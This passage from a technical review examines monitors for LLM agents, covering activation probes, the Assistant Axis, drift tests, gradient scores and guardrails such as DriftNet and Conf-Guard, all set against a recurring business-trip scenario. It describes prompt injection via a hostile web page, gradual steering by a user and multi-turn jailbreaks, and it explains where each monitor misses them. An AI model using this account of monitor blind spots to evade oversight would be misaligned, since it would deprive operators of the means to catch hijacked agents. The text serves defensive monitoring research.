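The method did less well on a private collection of about 13,000 examples, which included long documents, several languages, code and subtly worded attacks. Its AUROC was 0.934 and rose to 0.989 after retraining on similar data. Abdelnabi and colleagues write that it is unclear what the activations capture. Since some early layers already detect injections, they suspect the signal may come more from the structure of the text than from its meaning.

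### Later tests found shortcuts

These results come from old models and from single exchanges instead of long agent sessions. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) points out two assumptions that limit the method's use. The monitor needs the model's activations, which excludes hosted models, and it measures drift from the task supplied, not from a lasting role or limits set by an organisation. The second assumption fails in the gradual version of the Lisbon trip because every steering message comes from the employee. The method treats the employee's messages as trusted, so it would handle each one as a new task.

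A probe may score well without recognising attacks. Fomin combined 18 collections of malicious and harmless prompts, 105,000 texts in total. A probe on Llama's activations reached an AUROC of 0.996 when its training and test texts came from the same collections, and 0.912 when Fomin held out an entire collection for each test. Some collections contained only attacks and others only harmless texts, so a probe could score well by recognising the source. A classifier using the activations identified the source collection 89% of the time, and 96.6% of the time when it used features that another network had extracted from them.

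Abdelnabi and colleagues' test data included paragraphs and injected tasks from collections absent from the training data, so Fomin's claim that they left this problem unexamined seems too harsh. But they built those examples in the same way as the training examples, so the 0.934 on the private collection is probably a better guide to performance on unfamiliar data.

A probe can also score well by detecting a side effect of how researchers constructed the attack. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, tested a probe on an agent that reads screenshots of web pages. The probe separated clean pages from pages with a malicious banner almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.998. When they compared the malicious banner with a banner of scrambled letters, the AUROC was 0.489, no better than chance. The probe had apparently learned to detect banners, whether or not they were malicious.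 With only 20 test sessions, the true value of the second AUROC could be anywhere from about 0.33 to 0.65.

Dong and colleagues ran a much larger test on agents that work over many steps. They tested eight models, with between 2 billion and 2.8 trillion parameters, in AgentDojo, which simulates banking, office, Slack and travel-booking applications. When none of the applications, attacks or system prompts had appeared in the probes' training data, the AUROC was between 0.934 and 0.979. These figures are slightly inflated because the researchers used scores on the test data to choose which layer of each model to probe.

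Two months later, Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, reached 0.91 to 0.98 in a similar test without looking at the model, using only seven numbers that describe the position in the session and the lengths of the texts. This worked because AgentDojo's injections arrive at predictable moments and usually make the tool result longer.

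They then tested the probes on harder harmless cases. A *clean twin* is the same moment in the same task without the injection, and a *look-alike* is a harmless notice formatted like an attack. They also retrained the probes with such cases labelled as harmless. The table shows the share of each type that the median probe flagged at its default threshold.

| Training data | Applications | Clean twins | Harmless look-alikes | Plain-text attacks |
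|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Seen in training | 80% | 98% | 98% |
| With harmless matches added | Seen in training | 17% | 11% | 96% |
| Standard | New | 70% | 94% | 95% |
| With harmless matches added | New | 6% | 10% | 58% |

Better training data removed most of the false alarms, but the probes also missed many more plain-text attacks in new applications at this threshold. The standard probes had still learned something about injections, since they usually scored an attack higher than its clean counterpart (median AUROC of 0.87 in familiar applications).

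Kale and Vishwanath note that activation deltas hold the conversation fixed, which should make position less useful as a shortcut, but their own probes used activations without subtraction. An ordinary drift test on activations doesn't subtract anything either, and it has no labels from which to learn that position and length don't matter. If its reference sample comes from the first 30 steps in Lisbon, step 45 may look abnormal partly because the session is longer by then.

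### The Assistant Axis

A monitor can avoid much of this variation by tracking a single direction that represents a relevant property. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) looks for a direction in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B that shows how far each model is acting as its usual helpful assistant.

They had each model play 275 roles, such as a consultant, a ghost and a bard. Each role had five system prompts and 240 questions, or 1,200 answers in total. A second model checked whether each answer was in character. Lu and colleagues then averaged the middle-layer activations over all the tokens in the suitable answers, which gave a vector $r_i$ for each role. With $a$ as the corresponding average for the model's normal answers, the *Assistant Axis* is

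$$v = a - \frac{1}{R}\sum_{i=1}^{R} r_i,$$

where $R$ is the number of role vectors. The projection of a new reply onto $v$ is high when the model behaves like its usual assistant and low when it behaves like some other character.

The directions that distinguish roles explained only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations across ordinary chat replies. Lu and colleagues think the rest probably reflects content and syntax. A drift test on the whole vector would therefore respond mostly to what the model is writing about and how it builds its sentences.

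To test for persona drift, other language models played users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The projection stayed in the normal range in coding and writing conversations. It fell much further in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical discussions about AI, for all three models and all three simulated users. The projection stayed high after messages that asked for a checklist or a technical explanation, and fell when users pressed the model about its inner experience or disclosed emotional distress.

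The projection depended mainly on the latest message. Lu and colleagues used text embeddings of 15,000 user messages to predict the projection of the reply. The embeddings explained between 53% and 77% of the variance in the projection, but only 10% of the variance in its change since the previous reply. The second figure is lower partly because successive messages tend to be on similar subjects, so much of the predictable part cancels when one reply's projection is subtracted from the next.

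A falling projection therefore often reflects what the user has just said. The expense report would probably not set off the monitor, because it is another practical task. But the employee's requests for a better room and a split bill are practical too, so the projection would probably stay high even though the company was paying for the beach holiday.

Lu and colleagues also tested whether a low projection predicts harmful answers. They gave the model a role and an opening question, measured the projection of its reply, then asked a harmful question. They tested 2,750 combinations of role and opening question, each with 440 harmful questions. The model gave harmful answers more often when its first reply was further from the Assistant end. The correlation was 0.39 to 0.52, so the projection accounts for only 15% to 27% of the variation in the rate of harmful answers.

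Distance from the Assistant only partly predicts harmful answers. The angel and demon roles lie at similar distances, but the demon gave harmful answers more often, so a threshold on distance would flag both or neither. The projection was more informative at the Assistant end of the axis, where harmful answers were very rare. But the test covered only direct requests for harmful content, and an agent can also do harm while keeping a helpful tone, for example by mailing a passport scan to a stranger.

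The finding that personas stay stable in coding may not extend to long agent sessions. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 real sessions with coding agents, 48 of them on software engineering. They copied one session of 9,643 agent steps at 12 points and asked each copy questions such as which programming language it preferred. In a fresh chat, a model may reply that it has no preferences, but after hours of debugging it may answer "Python". The researchers compared each model's answers after real work with its answers after meaningless filler of the same length. For 17 of 23 models, the answers after real work scored at least 0.3 points lower on a 0-to-3 scale of assistant-like style.

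This drift often appeared at the first point tested instead of building up over the session, so a reference sample taken from the same session could already contain it. The drift wasn't necessarily harmful, since the real history made the models' tool calls more accurate when they continued the same coding task. Ding and colleagues attribute this to the useful context in the history. They measured answers, not activations, so the Assistant Axis might have stayed stable in these sessions.

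### A direction can change its meaning

Tracking a fixed direction also assumes that it means the same thing throughout the session. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found that this can fail. They identified a direction in Gemma 3 27B that separated true from false answers to yes-or-no questions. For a question $q$ with a true answer $a^+$ and a false answer $a^-$, they measured the margin

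$$m(q) = \phi(q, a^+) - \phi(q, a^-),$$

where $\phi$ is the score along the direction. A positive margin means that the true answer scores as more factual.

Lampinen and colleagues then replayed a conversation in which a model gradually comes to claim that it is conscious, and another in which it describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. Margins for general science questions stayed mostly stable, but margins for questions related to the conversation became negative, meaning that false answers scored as more factual than true ones. This was despite the researchers having trained the direction to withstand a prompt that tells the model to give opposite answers.

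An operator who uses standard questions to check a probe during a session could therefore find that it works well, even though its meaning has reversed for the subject under discussion. The conversations were extreme, and nobody has shown that the same reversal happens to the Assistant Axis or during office tasks. But gradual steering also works by building up context, so an operator should test a probe late in long sessions before relying on it there.

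### Unusual activations and different distributions

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally against treating distance as evidence. Many detectors measure how far an input's features are from those of the training data. Features are a network's internal values, usually from the layer just before its output. According to the paper, an input can have unusual features and still come from the training distribution, or have ordinary features and come from a different one.

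One reason activations may not register a difference is that the network never learned it. When an image classifier trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks was shown dogs, their features largely overlapped with those of cats, because nothing in training required the network to tell the two apart. A distance-based detector had an AUROC of 0.537, where 0.5 is chance.

Even when the difference is present, irrelevant features can hide it. On larger image models, keeping only the most useful directions raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the researchers needed the unfamiliar images to find those directions, and the best directions for one set of images made detection worse on others. Similarly, an operator has no examples of unknown attacks to find directions with, and directions chosen using known attacks may make detection of other attacks worse.

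A precise model of normal data doesn't solve it either. Suppose that normal scores have a mean of 0, attack scores have a mean of 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The evidence that a score $x$ gives for an attack is the log-likelihood ratio that CUSUM adds up:

$$\log\frac{p(x \mid \text{attack})}{p(x \mid \text{normal})} = 2x - 2.$$

Only about 1 normal score in 370 is as far from 0 as −3. But the log-likelihood ratio for a score of −3 is −8, so that score is about 3,000 times more likely under normal conditions than under attack. A score of 1.5 is unremarkable under normal conditions, but it is 2.7 times more likely under attack. An alarm for scores more than 2 away from 0 would flag the score of −3 and miss the score of 1.5. The ratio depends on how scores are distributed under attack as well as under normal conditions, so it can't be calculated from the normal distribution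 alone.

Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers, and it applies only partly to agents. A language model learns to predict all kinds of text, so it probably represents far more distinctions than a network trained to tell cats from trucks. Drift tests such as MMD also compare samples of many inputs instead of single inputs, but they can't detect a distinction that the activations don't represent.

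### A gradient signal in longer conversations

Gradients provide another internal signal. A gradient describes how each of a model's parameters would have to change to make a given output likelier. An existing method called GradSafe puts the word "Sure" after a prompt and computes the gradient for that reply. Harmful prompts tend to produce similar gradients in certain parameters, so the score is the cosine similarity

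$$S(x) = \cos\big(g(x), g_{\text{unsafe}}\big),$$

where $g(x)$ is the gradient for prompt $x$ and $g_{\text{unsafe}}$ is the average for known harmful prompts. Like a probe, it requires examples of what it should detect.

*Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (Sheta, Deuja and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this signal lasts when an attacker spreads a request over several messages. It scored the user's messages in windows of different lengths and kept the highest score in each conversation. The harmless examples were 2,000 real chatbot conversations. The attacks included 537 written by people and 149 successful ones generated by Crescendo, an automated method that starts with innocent questions and gradually escalates. The table gives the AUROC.

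| Messages scored together | Human-written attacks, Llama 3.1 8B | Crescendo attacks, Llama 3.1 8B | Human-written attacks, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| 7 | 0.74 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Full history | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.59 |

On Llama, more context made detection worse. In conversations with seven or more user messages, scoring single messages gave an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.74 for the full history. Sheta and colleagues attribute this to dilution, since each harmless message adds to the gradient and turns it away from the unsafe direction. But dilution can't be the whole explanation, because the full history worked best on Qwen, where no setting worked well.

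The Crescendo results are the most relevant to gradual steering. An AUROC near 0.3 means that successful attacks usually scored as *less* suspicious than ordinary conversations. The attacker made no attempt to evade the detector, but the attacker's messages were calm and formal, and the harmful content appeared in the model's replies, which the detector didn't score.

The choice of harmless conversations also had a large effect. The three-message window had an AUROC of 0.98 when the human-written attacks were compared with synthetic harmless conversations about cooking, travel and similar subjects. A threshold set on those synthetic conversations flagged 9% of them, but it flagged 91% of real harmless ones, which included role-play, emotional messages and technical instructions.

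Sheta and colleagues also tried to correct for context by subtracting or normalising a baseline score. This lowered the AUROC of the three-message window from 0.76 to between 0.67 and 0.72, so the correction seems to have removed part of the attack signal along with the harmless context. In a gradual attack, the earlier messages are part of the attack, so subtracting them removes some of the evidence. Activation deltas avoid this problem when the attack comes from a hostile page, because the text before the page is trustworthy.

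## Can a drift alarm tell a benign topic change from adversarial steering?

A drift alarm alone can't tell a benign topic change from adversarial steering, because a step's vector depends on both the subject of the work and the agent's behaviour. An operator can sometimes tell them apart with information that the reference sample lacks, such as records of normal work on the new subject or of who asked for the change.

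### Two causes, one alarm

Let $t$ be the topic of the session, $b$ the agent's behaviour, and $P_{t,b}$ the distribution of vectors that the two produce together. The reference sample comes from $P_{t_0,b_0}$, in which the agent plans a trip and acts as intended. A drift test checks whether recent vectors still come from that distribution:

$$H_0:\; P_{\text{recent}} = P_{t_0,b_0}.$$

The recent vectors come from $P_{t_1,b_0}$ after the switch to the expense report and from $P_{t_0,b_1}$ in the gradual version. If both distributions differ from the reference, the test rejects $H_0$ in both cases, given enough steps. The operator can conclude that the topic, the behaviour or both have changed, but not which.

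A longer session doesn't necessarily help. If $P_{t_1,b_0}$ and $P_{t_0,b_1}$ are the same distribution, no test on the vectors can separate them, even with unlimited data. Statisticians then say the cause is *not identified*. With text embeddings, this happens when two texts differ only in who wrote them.

More often the two distributions differ somewhat, and someone who knew both could check which fits the recent steps better. This comparison requires records of normal work on the new topic and examples of the attack, and a drift test uses neither.

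### How a harmless change can drown out an attack

Suppose each vector has two independent, normally distributed coordinates with variance 1. A new topic moves the mean of one coordinate by 3 standard deviations, and steering moves the mean of the other by 0.5. The KL divergences are

$$D_{\text{topic}} = \frac{3^2}{2} = 4.5, \qquad D_{\text{steering}} = \frac{0.5^2}{2} = 0.125.$$

The harmless topic change therefore gives 36 times as much evidence per step as the steering. With one false alarm allowed per 1,000 steps, Lorden's formula gives a detection delay of about 1.5 steps for the new topic and 55 for the steering. A monitor that measures squared distance from the reference mean also responds more strongly to the new topic, which raises the average squared distance by 9, while the steering raises it by 0.25.

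If the topic change and the steering happen at once, the divergence is 4.625 nats per step, and steering contributes less than 3% of it. An alarm would sound quickly, but almost entirely because of the topic change.

Raising the threshold doesn't solve this. Twenty steps of work on an expense report add about 90 nats, so a threshold high enough to avoid an alarm there would delay the alarm for steering until about 720 steps after the change. In *Context-Aware Drift Detection*, Cobb and Van Looveren (2022) describe reducing sensitivity as a common response to unwanted alarms and warn that it also hides the changes that matter.

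The sizes in this example are invented, and a hijack can move the vectors much further than 0.5 standard deviations. The alarm then comes sooner, but the operator still can't distinguish it from the alarm caused by the expense report.

### False alarms in ordinary conversations

Sudden changes of subject are routine in real conversations, as *Beyond Continuity* (2026) notes, although much research on multi-turn systems assumes a single coherent topic. Some monitors even treat a change of subject as a fault. Hafez, Nazeri and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence*, propose a measure called *bi-predictability*,

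$$P = \frac{I(S,A;S')}{H(S)+H(A)+H(S')}.$$

In a dialogue, $S$ is the conversation so far, $A$ is the model's reply and $S'$ is the next message the model receives. $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, and $I$ is the number of bits of information that the conversation and reply together provide about the next message. If $S$, $A$ and $S'$ each have an entropy of 4 bits and $I$ is 3 bits, then $P = 3/12 = 0.25$. If an unexpected message reduces $I$ to 1 bit, $P$ falls to $1/12 \approx 0.08$.

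Hafez and colleagues computed the measure from word-fragment frequencies in conversations between Llama 3.1 8B and three other models. After a 30-turn baseline, they injected contradictions, topic shifts and non-sequiturs. The monitor detected all three kinds of disruption in every trial, usually through a sharp drop in $P$. That is useful for finding any break in a conversation, but the monitor would also flag the expense report. $P$ correlated with embedding similarity in 29 of 34 test conditions, but with another model's ratings of quality in only 15.

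Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, tried to separate harmless conversations from *conversational risk accumulation*, their term for individually acceptable messages that add up to harm. They tracked three signals: the distance of the conversation's embedding from the user's initial intent, the amount of sensitive information disclosed, and any decline in the model's refusals. One version of their monitor takes a weighted sum of these signals. Another, CRA-Net, is a small neural network trained on labelled conversations. A variant of it, CRA-Net DA, adds training that discourages the network from recognising particular types of attack.

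The researchers ran the monitors on about 1,000 harmless conversations from ShareGPT, a collection of real chatbot logs. The table shows how many each version flagged. For the first two columns of results, they set thresholds to catch 90% of attacks in a simulated benchmark. For the last column, they set the thresholds using the harmless chats.

| Monitor | Benchmark with three attack types | Benchmark with five attack types | Threshold set on harmless chats |
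|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0% | not reported | not reported |
| CRA-Net | 20% | 80% | at most 1% |
| CRA-Net DA | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The weighted sum's 0% may not mean much. The paper lists the same threshold for it as for CRA-Net, but the two score on different scales, so the weighted sum may rarely reach it. When set to catch 90% of attacks, the weighted sum flagged 73% of the benchmark's own harmless conversations, which covered the same subjects as the attacks. For an earlier version of the benchmark, the paper's text gives false-alarm rates of 11.6% for CRA-Net and 0% for CRA-Net DA, but its table gives 0% and 60%.

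With thresholds set on harmless chats, CRA-Net caught 64% of the benchmark's attacks and CRA-Net DA caught all of them. But the false-alarm rates were measured on the same chats used to set the thresholds. Raising CRA-Net DA's threshold from 0.476 to 0.492 cut its false-alarm rate from 100% to 0%. The highest score of practically every harmless conversation therefore lay in that narrow range, and a small change in traffic could bring the false alarms back.

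In another test, Mishra and colleagues compared 750 gradual attacks with 132 ShareGPT conversations of the same length. The weighted sum had an AUROC of 0.083, which means that the harmless conversation scored higher than the attack in about 92% of pairs. They attribute this to the drift signal, which "responds to topical diversity rather than harmful content". But when they compared the same kind of attacks with 222 harmless conversations, drift alone had an AUROC of 0.616 while the weighted sum had 0.063, so another signal probably caused much of the reversal. Drift alone was still a poor guide, because at a threshold that caught 90% of attacks, it flagged 64% of harmless conversations.

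### Does the conversation's history help?

A monitor that reads the whole conversation can sometimes recognise that an alarming message is harmless. Qiu and Li (2026), in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, tested this with a detector that compares an embedding with two sets of *prototypes*, the centres of clusters of harmful and harmless examples. If $d_h$ and $d_b$ are the distances to the nearest harmful and harmless prototypes, the score is

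$$p = \frac{e^{-d_h/T}}{e^{-d_h/T}+e^{-d_b/T}},$$

where $T$ controls how sharply the score responds to the difference. The score depends on which set is closer, so a text that is far from both isn't automatically suspicious. The method needs labelled examples to train the encoder and build the prototypes.

The researchers replayed multi-turn conversations and counted a conversation as flagged if any turn crossed the threshold. When given only the current message, the detector flagged 51.2% of harmless conversations and missed 6.3% of attacks. When given all the user's messages so far, it flagged 22.0% of harmless conversations and missed 4.2% of attacks. The test was deliberately difficult, since about half of the harmless conversations contained harmful or toxic vocabulary. It didn't specifically examine changes of topic.

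Repeated checks on partial conversations seem to cause many of these false alarms. On complete prompts from the same dataset, the detector flagged 11.0% of harmless examples, and an ordinary classifier on the same embeddings flagged 10.7%. In the turn-by-turn replay, that classifier flagged 100% of harmless conversations. Qiu and Li chose both thresholds using complete prompts, and a fragment of a conversation can look quite different from the whole.

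More history doesn't always improve detection, though. In the gradient study by Sheta and colleagues, using the full history made detection worse on Llama. History alone also doesn't show whether the user wanted the change or had the authority to ask for it.

### Comparing steps on the same topic

One remedy is to compare expense-report steps only with earlier expense-report steps. Suppose a monitor's score averages 0.2 on travel steps and 0.6 on expense steps, and the reference contains equal numbers of both, so its overall average is 0.4. A session that now consists entirely of expense steps averages 0.6, so an ordinary test finds a shift of 0.2, but a comparison with earlier expense steps finds none.

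Cobb and Van Looveren turn this into a general test. The operator chooses a context variable $c$, such as the topic, whose distribution may change freely. The test then asks whether the vectors have the same distribution as before *given* their context. For $n$ recent contexts $c_i$, it estimates

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\text{MMD}^2\big(P_{\text{recent}}(\cdot\mid c_i),\,P_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid c_i)\big).$$

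The estimate uses information from steps with similar contexts, so the monitor doesn't need to divide sessions into separate topics. To set the threshold, the method estimates how likely a step with each context is to be recent, then reassigns the labels "recent" and "reference" with those probabilities. An ordinary permutation test would give the wrong threshold because it would break the link between topic and time.

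The method assumes *overlap*, meaning that the reference includes every context found in the recent steps. It also assumes that the context accounts for all harmless differences between the two samples. For example, if the vectors change as a session gets longer, the test may report this change as drift unless the context includes the position in the session.

In the Lisbon example, the expense report would not set off the alarm if the company had enough records of similar reports. If the agent had never handled one, the test would have nothing to compare it with, and the operator would have to decide what to do about unfamiliar topics.

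After the agent reads the hostile page, the monitor would compare the email containing the passport scan with other emails to hotels. The attachment might stand out, but the evidence would come from only one or two steps.

Gradual steering would still be difficult to detect. Comparing steps within the same topic removes the 3-standard-deviation shift caused by the topic change, but steering still provides only 0.125 nats of evidence per step. The monitor could also miss the attack if it infers the topic from the text of the steps themselves, because it may compare the beach booking with other beach bookings and find nothing unusual.

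### Removing what the request predicts

Another approach is to predict the vector from what the user asked for and test only the remainder. If $q_t$ is the user's latest request and $\hat f$ a model fitted to normal sessions, the monitor tests

$$r_t = x_t - \hat f(q_t),$$

where $x_t$ is the step's vector. Activation deltas apply a similar idea to outside documents, except that they subtract measured activations instead of predicted ones.

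This requires accurate predictions. In the two-coordinate example, a prediction that removes 80% of the topic's shift leaves 0.6 standard deviations, more than the 0.5 from steering. The prediction has to remove more than five-sixths of the shift before steering produces more evidence than the harmless change. Real requests may not contain enough information to predict the shift that accurately. The user's message predicted only part of the variation that Lu and colleagues measured along the Assistant Axis, even though that is a single direction.

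A model trained on earlier expense reports could predict most of the change in embeddings or activations when an employee asks for another report. On an unfamiliar task, the model's prediction errors could look like drift.

The hostile page suits this method best. The employee asked for a comparison of hotels, which doesn't predict an email with a passport scan, so the remainder should be large. A defence called MELON applies similar reasoning to the agent's actions. *DriftNet* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) describes MELON as comparing the agent's next action with and without the user's task. If the action stays the same without the task, the tool results probably caused it.

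The operator has to choose the baseline for measuring drift carefully. For systems that answer from retrieved documents, Mishra and colleagues suggest using the average embedding of recently retrieved text. If a retrieved page is hostile, that average would include the attacker's instruction, so obeying the instruction would look less like drift.

Subtracting the request also fails when the user is the attacker. In the gradual version, the employee asks the agent to split the hotel bill and the agent does so. The request predicts the action, so little remains to test, and a more accurate prediction model would make this attack even harder to detect.

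### Watching a direction tied to behaviour

The monitor can instead track the vector along a single direction that reflects behaviour. In the two-coordinate example, this would be the coordinate that steering moves. The expense report would then cause no false alarm, but steering would still take about 55 steps to detect by Lorden's formula.

It also needs a direction along which topic changes cause little shift. A topic shift of 3 standard deviations at right angles to the chosen direction adds nothing to the shift measured along it. If the direction tilts 10 degrees towards the topic shift, the contribution is $3\sin 10^\circ \approx 0.52$ standard deviations, slightly more than the steering. An operator can check for this overlap with familiar topics, but not with one that hasn't come up yet.

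CRA-Net, a detector from Mishra and colleagues, uses the model's refusals as a signal. It was tested on three types of attack, each time with one type left out of the training data. When the omitted type was the one in which the user gradually wears down the model's refusals, the AUROC was 1.00 on the original benchmark and 0.91 on a paraphrased version. For the other two types, it was between 0.00 and 0.45. The researchers credit the falling refusal rate for the good result, which makes sense because that signal isn't tied to a particular subject. But they identified refusals by keywords, and these labels agreed with Llama Guard's on only 11.5% of 200 test turns, so it isn't clear exactly what the signal measures.

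In the Lisbon session, an alarm that fires when the refusal rate falls would correctly not fire on the expense report. It would miss the hostile page if the agent complied immediately, and it would catch gradual steering only if the agent first refused the employee's requests and later gave in. The projection onto the Assistant Axis would probably stay high in all three versions, and a probe for injected instructions could at best catch the hostile page.

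### Checking who asked for the change

The fourth remedy is to compare the change with a record of what trusted people requested. After an alarm, the monitor searches for a message in which the employee requested an expense report. If it finds one, it can accept the new topic and switch to a suitable reference sample.

A detector can use facts outside the vectors to tell a benign topic change from adversarial steering. Pinjari and Saint-Germain explain that forwarding a document may be routine or theft, depending on whether the recipient is among the user's known contacts. Their detector, DriftNet, therefore combines embeddings of an agent's steps with features such as whether an action targets someone outside the user's known contacts and organisation. It learns from labelled examples to mark where an injection entered and which later actions served the attacker.

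On simulated sessions, DriftNet identified the exact point of entry in 98.7% of attacks. It flagged 2.9% of harmless sessions that were designed to look suspicious, and none of the 218 sessions in which the agent resisted an injection. These figures probably overstate its performance on real traffic. The sessions have only 3 to 11 steps and come from a single generator, and a simple lookup of the people and organisations in them can classify 86% correctly. The world features avoid this shortcut by design, but the text embeddings might still allow it.

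For the Lisbon trip, a check on who requested each action would allow the expense report. It would flag the passport email because the employee never requested it and the address is unfamiliar. It might also flag a legitimate first email to a hotel, unless the employee had approved that contact.

In the gradual version, the monitor must distinguish the employee's authority from the company's. The employee may choose the destination and the subject of the work, but only the company can raise the price cap or waive approval. A monitor that treats everything the employee says as authorised will accept the split bill, but one that has the company's rules can reject it without a drift test.

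When no explicit rule covers the case, another language model can assess the user's intent. *TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to look for signs of manipulation across a conversation, write an innocent and a hostile interpretation, and score how plausible each is. The share of turns with at least one sign of manipulation rose from 4% at turn 1 to 85% by turn 7 during multi-turn attacks, but stayed near zero in harmless multi-turn conversations.

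With TRACE, an average of 14.5% of attacks succeeded across seven attack methods, compared with 74.9% against the original model. Miah and colleagues also tested a filter that places the conversation in an embedding space and learns a boundary around the safe region. With this filter, 7.5% of attacks succeeded for two methods, but more than 85% did for two others. The comparison favours assessing intent over measuring distance in embedding space, although TRACE learned from thousands of labelled attacks. A similar monitor for the Lisbon agent would need to know the company's travel policy, because a request for two smaller bills doesn't sound harmful by itself.

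### What Conf-Guard guarantees

A monitor can be guaranteed to stop a chosen share of attacks even if it cannot recognise a harmless topic change. *Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) provides such a guarantee using *conformal prediction*, which sets thresholds from the ranks of past scores without assuming how those scores are distributed.

Conf-Guard gives every turn a safety score and stops the conversation when the score falls to a threshold. The score's components include the output of an existing jailbreak classifier and the distance from the turn's text embedding to its five nearest neighbours in a collection of harmless turns. The distance component resembles a drift test, but a harmless turn only has to be close to some familiar subject, not to the average of all subjects.

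To set the threshold, the operator collects $n$ malicious conversations and marks when each first produced an unsafe reply. The method picks the least strict threshold that would have stopped at least $(n+1)\gamma$ of them in time, where $\gamma$ is the desired success rate. With 60 conversations and $\gamma = 0.9$, $(n+1)\gamma$ is 54.9, so the threshold must stop at least 55. With only 15 conversations and $\gamma = 0.95$, it is 15.2, which is more than the number of conversations, so the method halts every new conversation immediately.

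If $\tau$ is the last turn shown to the user and $\tau_*$ the last turn before the first unsafe reply, the guarantee for a new malicious conversation is

$$\Pr(\tau \leq \tau_*) \geq \gamma.$$

At most a fraction $1-\gamma$ of attacks should therefore produce an unsafe reply that the user sees. This bound is an average over the random choice of calibration attacks and the new attack, so it may not hold for every type of attack.

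The guarantee requires the old and new malicious conversations to be exchangeable, though the turns within each conversation may depend on one another. The operator must also choose the score independently of the calibration conversations. When Zhang and colleagues tested attack strategies that were absent from calibration, the guaranteed rate still held in most cases but not all. Protection against new attacks was the main reason to use a drift test, but an attacker who invents a new kind of hostile page violates the exchangeability assumption.

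The guarantee doesn't limit false alarms either. A monitor that immediately halts every conversation, including harmless ones about expense reports, would satisfy it. The operator has to measure false alarms separately on realistic harmless sessions.

Zhang and colleagues tested Conf-Guard on real chats from WildChat and attack prompts written by human testers. When it stopped 5% of harmless conversations, 19.8% of attacks succeeded against a model with its usual safety behaviour, and 47.2% against one instructed to be more compliant. With the best existing classifier, 31.4% and 56.2% succeeded. Distance from harmless examples can therefore add useful information to a trained classifier. Conf-Guard did much better on four fully simulated datasets, where only 3.4% to 12.5% of attacks succeeded. Both the attacks and the harmless chats differed between the real and simulated tests, so it isn't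 clear which caused the difference.

### Agents with one narrow job

Drift tests make most sense for an agent whose normal work hardly varies. For example, an agent might only read hotel invoices and copy the totals into a ledger. Its users never ask it to plan a trip or write a report, so the topic stays at $t_0$. A change in the vectors is then much more likely to mean that something is wrong.

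The comparison between harmless variation and steering in the two-coordinate example also reverses. If harmless variation shifts the vectors by at most 0.2 standard deviations, it contributes at most 0.02 nats per step. Steering of 0.5 standard deviations contributes 0.125 nats, over six times as much. If an attacker makes the agent browse the web or write to strangers, the vectors could shift by 3 standard deviations and trigger an alarm within two steps. For this agent, an unfamiliar topic would itself be a good reason to investigate.

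The experimental support is mostly indirect. Leong's monitor raised far fewer false alarms on a single collection of prompts than on mixed traffic, which suggests that uniform traffic helps. The pattern in Pinjari and Saint-Germain's simulated sessions also fits this, since DriftNet raised 14 false alarms, mostly in web browsing and coding, and none in 209 medical sessions. But DriftNet is a trained detector, and its generator may have produced less varied medical sessions than a real clinic would. A convincing test would run a drift monitor for months on a narrow agent in actual use, with new document formats, software updates and seasonal changes in the work, but none of these studies did that.

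Some attacks remain hard to detect even when the agent's work is narrow. If an attacker replaces the bank account number on an invoice, the text embedding may barely change. A list of approved accounts would catch the new number immediately, and such lists are easier to write for an agent with one job. Slow steering within the normal job still takes about 55 steps to detect in the example, even without topic changes.

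A company could create these conditions by replacing its general office agent with separate travel and expense agents, each with its own reference sample and tools. If the employee asked the travel agent for an expense report, a drift alarm would still be false as a warning of an attack, but it would correctly indicate that the request belonged with the expense agent.

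## How do drift alarms compare with trained detectors when attacks are rare?

When attacks are rare, most alarms are false unless the monitor flags very few clean sessions. Some trained detectors flag that few on familiar traffic, while the drift-based monitors described so far flag far more. But trained detectors can fail badly on unfamiliar traffic, so an operator might still use a drift test to check on them.

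### What share of alarms are real?

The *base rate* $\pi$ is the share of all sessions that are in fact attacked. If a monitor has detection rate $d$ and false-alarm rate $f$, then a fraction $\pi d$ of all sessions are attacked and set off the alarm, and a fraction $(1-\pi)f$ are clean and set it off anyway. The share of alarms that are real, called the *precision*, is therefore

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}.$$

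Suppose the company in the Lisbon example runs 1,000 sessions a day, and 2% of them are attacked. Its monitor detects 90% of attacks and flags 5% of clean sessions. That 5% is about the rate expected for 50-step sessions with an average run length of 1,000 steps. The 20 attacked sessions produce 18 alarms and the 980 clean ones produce 49, so 18 of the 67 alarms (27%) are real.

Dividing real alarms by false ones shows what it would take to do better:

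$$\frac{\text{real alarms}}{\text{false alarms}} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \cdot \frac{d}{f}.$$

If 2% of sessions are attacked, there are 49 clean sessions for every attacked one. For at least half the alarms to be real, the detection rate must be at least 49 times the false-alarm rate. A monitor that detects 80% of attacks can then flag at most $0.80/49 \approx 1.6\%$ of clean sessions. If one session in 1,000 is attacked, the limit falls to 0.08%.

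Reducing false alarms usually helps more than catching the last few attacks. In the first example, raising the detection rate from 90% to 100% would increase precision from 27% to 29%, while halving the false-alarm rate would increase precision to 42%.

Harmless changes of subject can also set off a drift test. If a fifth of clean sessions contain a switch like the one to the expense report, and each switch sets off an alarm, the company gets 196 false alarms a day from these switches alone. With 90% detection, precision is then at most 8%.

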